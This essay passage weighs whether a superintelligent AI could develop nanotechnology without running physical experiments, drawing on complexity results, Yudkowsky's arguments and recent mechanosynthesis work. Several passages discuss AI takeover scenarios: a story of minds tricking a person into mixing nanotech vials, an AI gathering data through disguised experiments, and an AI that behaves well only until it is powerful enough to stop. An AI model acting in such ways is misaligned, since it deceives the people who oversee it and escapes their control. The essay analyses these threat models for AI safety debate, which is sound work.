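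Those numbers are better for the AI than anonymousaisafety's argument would suggest, but they depend heavily on the three mechanisms being independent. If one simulation program designed all three, a blind spot in that program may cause them all to fail together. The obvious way to discover such a blind spot is to build one of the mechanisms and test it.

Chaos limits prediction even where the physical laws are simple. Jeffrey Heninger illustrated this in 2023 with a game of pinball. Suppose each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by five. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces, which is nearly the width of the ball. Better measurement helps little, because making the initial error a thousand times smaller lets us predict only about four more bounces.

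No amount of intelligence would make it possible to forecast 12 bounces of a pinball, but a player can keep the ball in play without doing so. A commenter on *Contra EY* made the same point about three bodies moving under gravity, and said an AI should not rely on a chaotic system over long periods unless it can make small adjustments along the way. Engineers mostly build machines that damp out errors. Chaos is a bigger obstacle to a plan whose later stages nobody can adjust, such as releasing something into the atmosphere and expecting it to behave as intended everywhere.

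### The proofs of autumn 2026

Sokolsky's post appeals to limits on computation that were mostly conjectures in 2022. AI systems have since proved some conjectures of this kind and refuted others. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the proofs establish that no calculation using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Permanents occur in physics, for example in the exact description of identical photons passing through mirrors and beam splitters.

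This limit is now certain, but modest. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow reports that the calculation for an n × n table needs at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations, where Ω hides a constant. If that constant were 1, a table with a thousand rows would need at least about three million operations, which is trivial for a modern computer. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), so the true minimum could be anywhere in an enormous range. The proof also covers only calculations made of additions and multiplications, while ordinary programs can use other operations too.

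Other supposed limits turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had widely assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps.

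The evidence for the 3SUM assumption was always weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, explains that only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, whereas an efficient method for one NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for everything in NP. The exponential-time hypothesis, which was refuted later in October, was more closely related to P ≠ NP. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about satisfying logical conditions, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithm is faster than that, but still far from efficient. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of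 a set of cities.

Matrix multiplication is a basic operation in most physical simulations. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) records that the best known exponent fell from about 2.371 in August to 2.25 in October, and that OpenAI proved 2.25 optimal in November. Gasarch had considered that someone might improve on 2.25, but not that someone might prove improvement impossible.

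A proof of the unique games conjecture bears on the advice to approximate. It was among the solutions to 372 open problems that OpenAI released at once in October, as *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer even slightly closer to the best one than known methods guarantee. But the guarantee has to cover every case, so a designer who can choose easy cases escapes this limit too.

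P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine", though a commenter on his post replied that AI may soon do centuries of mathematical research in months. Fortnow has also admitted that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI would be finding proofs within five years. But a proof either way would not show an AI whether a particular protein works. Even if P equalled NP, exact quantum simulation might remain out of reach for ordinary computers, because nobody has shown that an efficient method for solving NP problems would lead to an efficient method for simulating quantum systems.

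The AI systems behind these results could also test their work entirely on a computer. A program called Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so a system can find its mistakes and try again. Protein designers have no such checker. An exact simulation would come closest, but it takes far too much computation for most proteins, so designers still send their best candidates to a laboratory.

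## How much can be worked out from existing data

An AI that had to send its designs to a laboratory could still finish quickly if it needed only a few tests. It might learn more from each test than a human would, or get most of what it needs from existing data. Yudkowsky has argued for many years that a better mind could do both.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky made the case in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, one change per second, and after a month and a half they have sent about four million bits, which form a picture of objects in another universe. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and people work out the other universe's physics from the first few. Much later they learn that the senders are slow and not very bright. The people talk their way onto the senders' internet, read a handful of physics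 papers, solve the senders' equivalent of protein folding, and trick someone there into mixing vials that arrive in the post and contain the first stage of a nanotechnology. All of this takes three days in the senders' time.

The story tells the nanotechnology scenario of "AGI Ruin" from the AI's side. The humans run no experiments of their own before the vials, but they learn from experiments that the senders ran and wrote up, and they have half a billion years to think.

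Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would have Einstein's "under direct consideration".

Under the log₂ N limit, singling out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses takes at least 30 bits. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has more than seven million. That sounds like plenty, but Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. Bayes' rule shows what this means for two theories, A and B:

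odds after = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If both theories predict the same pictures, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many frames arrive. For a slow object near the ground, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion. That is about a nanometre over a fall of one metre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, made this objection at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The video would not even favour Newton. Two falling apples move downwards side by side and not towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but in ten seconds this would move each of them only about a nanometre. (titotal's post gives a tenth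 of that, through an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. The AI could explain everything it saw by supposing that the camera was on an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, but only with apparatus that he used for that purpose and shielded from draughts.

titotal also showed readers an apple and some grass and invited them to deduce general relativity, then revealed that both pictures were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory.

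Defenders answered that Yudkowsky had claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity. One commenter added that the theory might not look complicated to a mind that knew the mathematics of curved spaces well. titotal replied that the theory looked natural to Einstein because he already knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light, which three frames of an apple would not reveal. The modest version of Yudkowsky's claim may well be true, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between designs.

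### Data about nanomachines

A real AGI would have the whole scientific literature, as titotal grants. Another LessWrong contributor, dankrad, argued in *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) that this would not be enough either. Engineers can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have studied every chip on it thoroughly, but nobody has studied the parts of a nanomachine that thoroughly. An AI might try to collect the missing data secretly, through experiments that seem to be about something else, but dankrad thought most of the data could only come from the molecules the AI planned to use. Physicists similarly build accelerators because measurements at low energies don't show what happens at high ones. dankrad doubted that even 10,000 parallel attempts would succeed without a chance to learn from the results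 and try again.

Yudkowsky replied that in 2008 this style of thinking would have ruled out predicting how proteins fold. He had claimed then only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins chosen to be easy, and AlphaFold later did it for natural ones. This is a good reason to distrust confident pessimism. But AlphaFold had more than 100,000 measured protein structures to learn from, and nobody has a comparable collection for nanomachines.

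Another commenter compared dankrad to someone in the 1500s insisting that people would never know what the Sun is made of, because nobody can go there and take samples. Astronomers found out by matching lines in the spectrum of sunlight with lines that chemists had produced by heating known elements, so the indirect evidence became useful only after someone had experimented on the right materials. The commenter was not sure enough to bet at even odds that a superintelligence could design nanobots with no experiments of its own, but would have picked "yes" if forced to choose.

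### "Diamondoid bacteria"

In September 2023 titotal looked into what scientists had achieved. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but a real research programme on diamondoid mechanosynthesis was behind it. Mechanosynthesis here means building diamond-like structures by mechanically pushing reactive molecules into place, instead of letting them collide at random as in ordinary chemistry. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a collaboration on it from the early 2000s and hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030.

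titotal explains that the basic step is to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. No tool at that scale can simply grip the atoms and let go. titotal compares the step to a bricklayer gluing a brick to one hand, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping the hand away. In one set of simulations, the carbon came away with the tool four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the same tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

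No experiment got far enough to settle this. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurry images of its surface, then moved to silicon and got a mechanical switch to work. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used a scanning probe, the kind of microscope that can move single atoms, to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. In the comments, titotal put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible at 0 to 10%, but thought it more than 95% likely that some material would allow self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria.

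The best criticism was that the current rate of human research is irrelevant. A commenter asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years, and guessed there was about a 50% chance they could build some sort of very powerful nanofactory. titotal answered that AIs working through human laboratories would work at human speed, and that an automated laboratory would itself take more than a few years to build. The commenter thought that with a cooperative nation's help, the AI might have an automated laboratory in a year or two. Both admitted they had little evidence for these numbers.

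Experiments have moved faster than titotal expected. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) that it could remove a single chosen hydrogen atom from silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of this work, and *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the experiments, connects it to their two decades of theory.

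The company's tool is a molecule standing upright on a surface, with two carbon atoms attached to a germanium atom at its top. A silicon chip comes down until it bonds to the carbon, then pulls away, which breaks a bond. The calculated strength of the carbon's bond is 5.213 electronvolts to germanium and 5.184 to silicon, too close to predict the outcome. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the carbon stayed on a bare silicon chip in 107 of 197 attempts. Often the tool tore out a silicon atom instead. Cowie and colleagues first covered the chip with hydrogen, except at the two spots where the carbon should go, and succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts.

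Blue and colleagues also wanted a tool that would reliably remove silicon atoms. They replaced the germanium with carbon, which should bind more tightly, at 5.488 electronvolts, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. So existing theory was accurate enough to guide the design when bond strengths differed by 0.3 electronvolts, but not when they differed by 0.03. An AI that knew only the theory could have proposed the second tool with some confidence, but it would have needed the experiments to know how the first one behaved.

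This is very far from a nanofactory. The largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, and the team built it at 4 degrees above absolute zero. If each placement succeeds 93% of the time, a sequence of 100 will succeed about once in 1,400 tries, unless the builder can repair mistakes along the way. Progress was also slow. According to a biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, one of the company's scientists joined its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008, about eighteen years before these demonstrations.

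### Waiting for results

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (2025), part of the online material for their book, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours and is only 2.5 times faster.

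The same sum works for Sokolsky's estimate of 30 years. If a share w of that time is unavoidable waiting, and the AI does everything else s times faster, the project takes

30 × (w + (1 − w)/s) years.

However large s becomes, the total can't fall below 30w years, which is 3 years if waiting takes up 10% of the time and 15 years if it takes up half. These percentages are only examples, since nobody has measured w for a technology that doesn't exist.

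Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to reduce the waiting as well, and suggest several ways to do it:

- It could notice that earlier observations already contain the answer.
- It could find a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many quick and unreliable ones in parallel.
- It could test many things at once and untangle the confusing results by thinking harder.
- It could build something that runs experiments faster, such as a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that it does not have to wait for people in a laboratory.
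- It could take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is right.

If an AI had to wait only a fifth as long, the 3 years would become about 7 months and the 15 years 3 years. Their suggestions therefore matter a great deal, although the radio-controlled bacterium is itself a new technology that somebody would have to get working.

Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are less impressive. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule, a saving of 13%. They point out that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after methods and equipment had improved, but those improvements came from trial and error in laboratories. The famous test of Einstein's theory during a solar eclipse came three and a half years after the theory, not eight as they write. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because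 the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. That is fair, but the theory could be checked without a new experiment because astronomers had already spent a long time measuring that orbit.

Space probes are their best example. Launching one is so expensive that engineers put enormous effort into getting it right, and fit it with general-purpose instruments in case they think of new experiments later. But they also test the parts on Earth for years before launch.

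### Getting it right the first time

Thane Ruthenis goes further in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023), arguing that a good strategy depends only on the structure of the environment and the goal, and that practice helps only by revealing that structure. Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see, without playing a game, that the centre square is a good opening.

Commenters objected that people need practice because nobody gives them the rules. Ruthenis answered that they can often learn the rules elsewhere. In principle, engineers could learn how to build a rocket from small experiments without rockets, though this would usually cost far more than building prototypes. Ruthenis also suspects that existing data are already almost enough to work out nanotechnology, and cites AlphaFold as the precedent. Another commenter argued that no intelligence could play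 an unfamiliar, worn pinball table well from a photograph, but one with good sensors might need a few measurements where a human needs thousands of games. The same commenter thought the final state would be the same whether an AI compressed 500 years of research into five weeks or fifty years, but Sokolsky and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about that difference in time.

Ruthenis noticed that people who think an AI would need experiments to develop nanotechnology often also think humans need an AGI to experiment on before they can align one. Ruthenis rejects both claims and concludes that humans could in principle solve alignment in advance. Yudkowsky's position looks lopsided by comparison, because he thinks an AI could get nanotechnology right on its first try but humans can't get alignment right on their first critical try.

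Yudkowsky can answer that the AI would be much smarter than we are, and that molecules behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, while an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. His position is therefore consistent, but it depends on the AI being so much better that it can do without the retries that all human engineering has relied on. Sokolsky's argument also raises a difficulty for his own side, because if nothing new works without trial and error, then alignment won't either. The years an AI spends in the laboratory help only if humans use that time to run informative experiments on it. One commenter thought the more important question was whether people would get to practise on systems only slightly more capable than themselves before they had to align vastly superhuman ones.

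*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes a small workshop experiment. A metal ball rolls down a toy-car ramp and off the edge of a table, and participants have to say where to put a cup on the floor so that the ball lands in it. They can measure whatever they like and try out parts of the run, but they get only one complete run.

In the write-up, which dramatises several real sessions, a participant called Alison calculates the ball's speed from the height of the ramp. She almost forgets to account for the ball's spin, which takes two-sevenths of a solid ball's energy and makes it about 15% slower. She still misses, because the ramp bends under the ball. She had noticed the bending but decided it couldn't matter much. Robert films the ball rolling to the bottom of the ramp, works out its speed from the frames, and calculates only the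 flight. He then moves the cup half an inch on a hunch, and the ball goes in.

About 5 to 15% of participants succeed, and roughly half of those are lucky. One made a factor-of-two error that happened to give the right answer on that day's ramp. Some readers took the low success rate as a sign that even a superintelligence would fail at nanotechnology, while others pointed out that a few people had found a reliable method. But Robert's method was to test nearly everything except the final step, and one reader felt that letting the ball run the whole length of the ramp was close to cheating. An AI could copy him only if it had some way to test the parts of its nanomachine.

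### Discoveries in 2026

AI has made its most impressive discoveries in mathematics, which requires no physical experiments. In October 2026, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced that dozens of AI agents had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents found errors, most of them minor, that mathematicians had missed. All the information they needed already existed, and they got more out of it than earlier readers had.

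The outcome was different in biology that year. In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system used to edit genes. CNN reported the following month, in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that a researcher who had trained at the University of Copenhagen considered it essentially the same as an unpublished finding a team there had shared with Claude. Whoever deserves the credit, the agents could find the system in existing data, but in early October nobody knew what it did, and the obvious way to find out was to make the enzymes and see what they do.

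AI can also direct such laboratory work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which they connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making proteins with cell machinery outside living cells. GPT-5 cut the cost by 40% compared with the best previous result, but needed about 36,000 different reaction mixtures to do it. That is a lot of trial and error to improve a process that biologists already understood fairly well. However, the robots ran thousands of mixtures at a time, so GPT-5 had to wait for results only six times.
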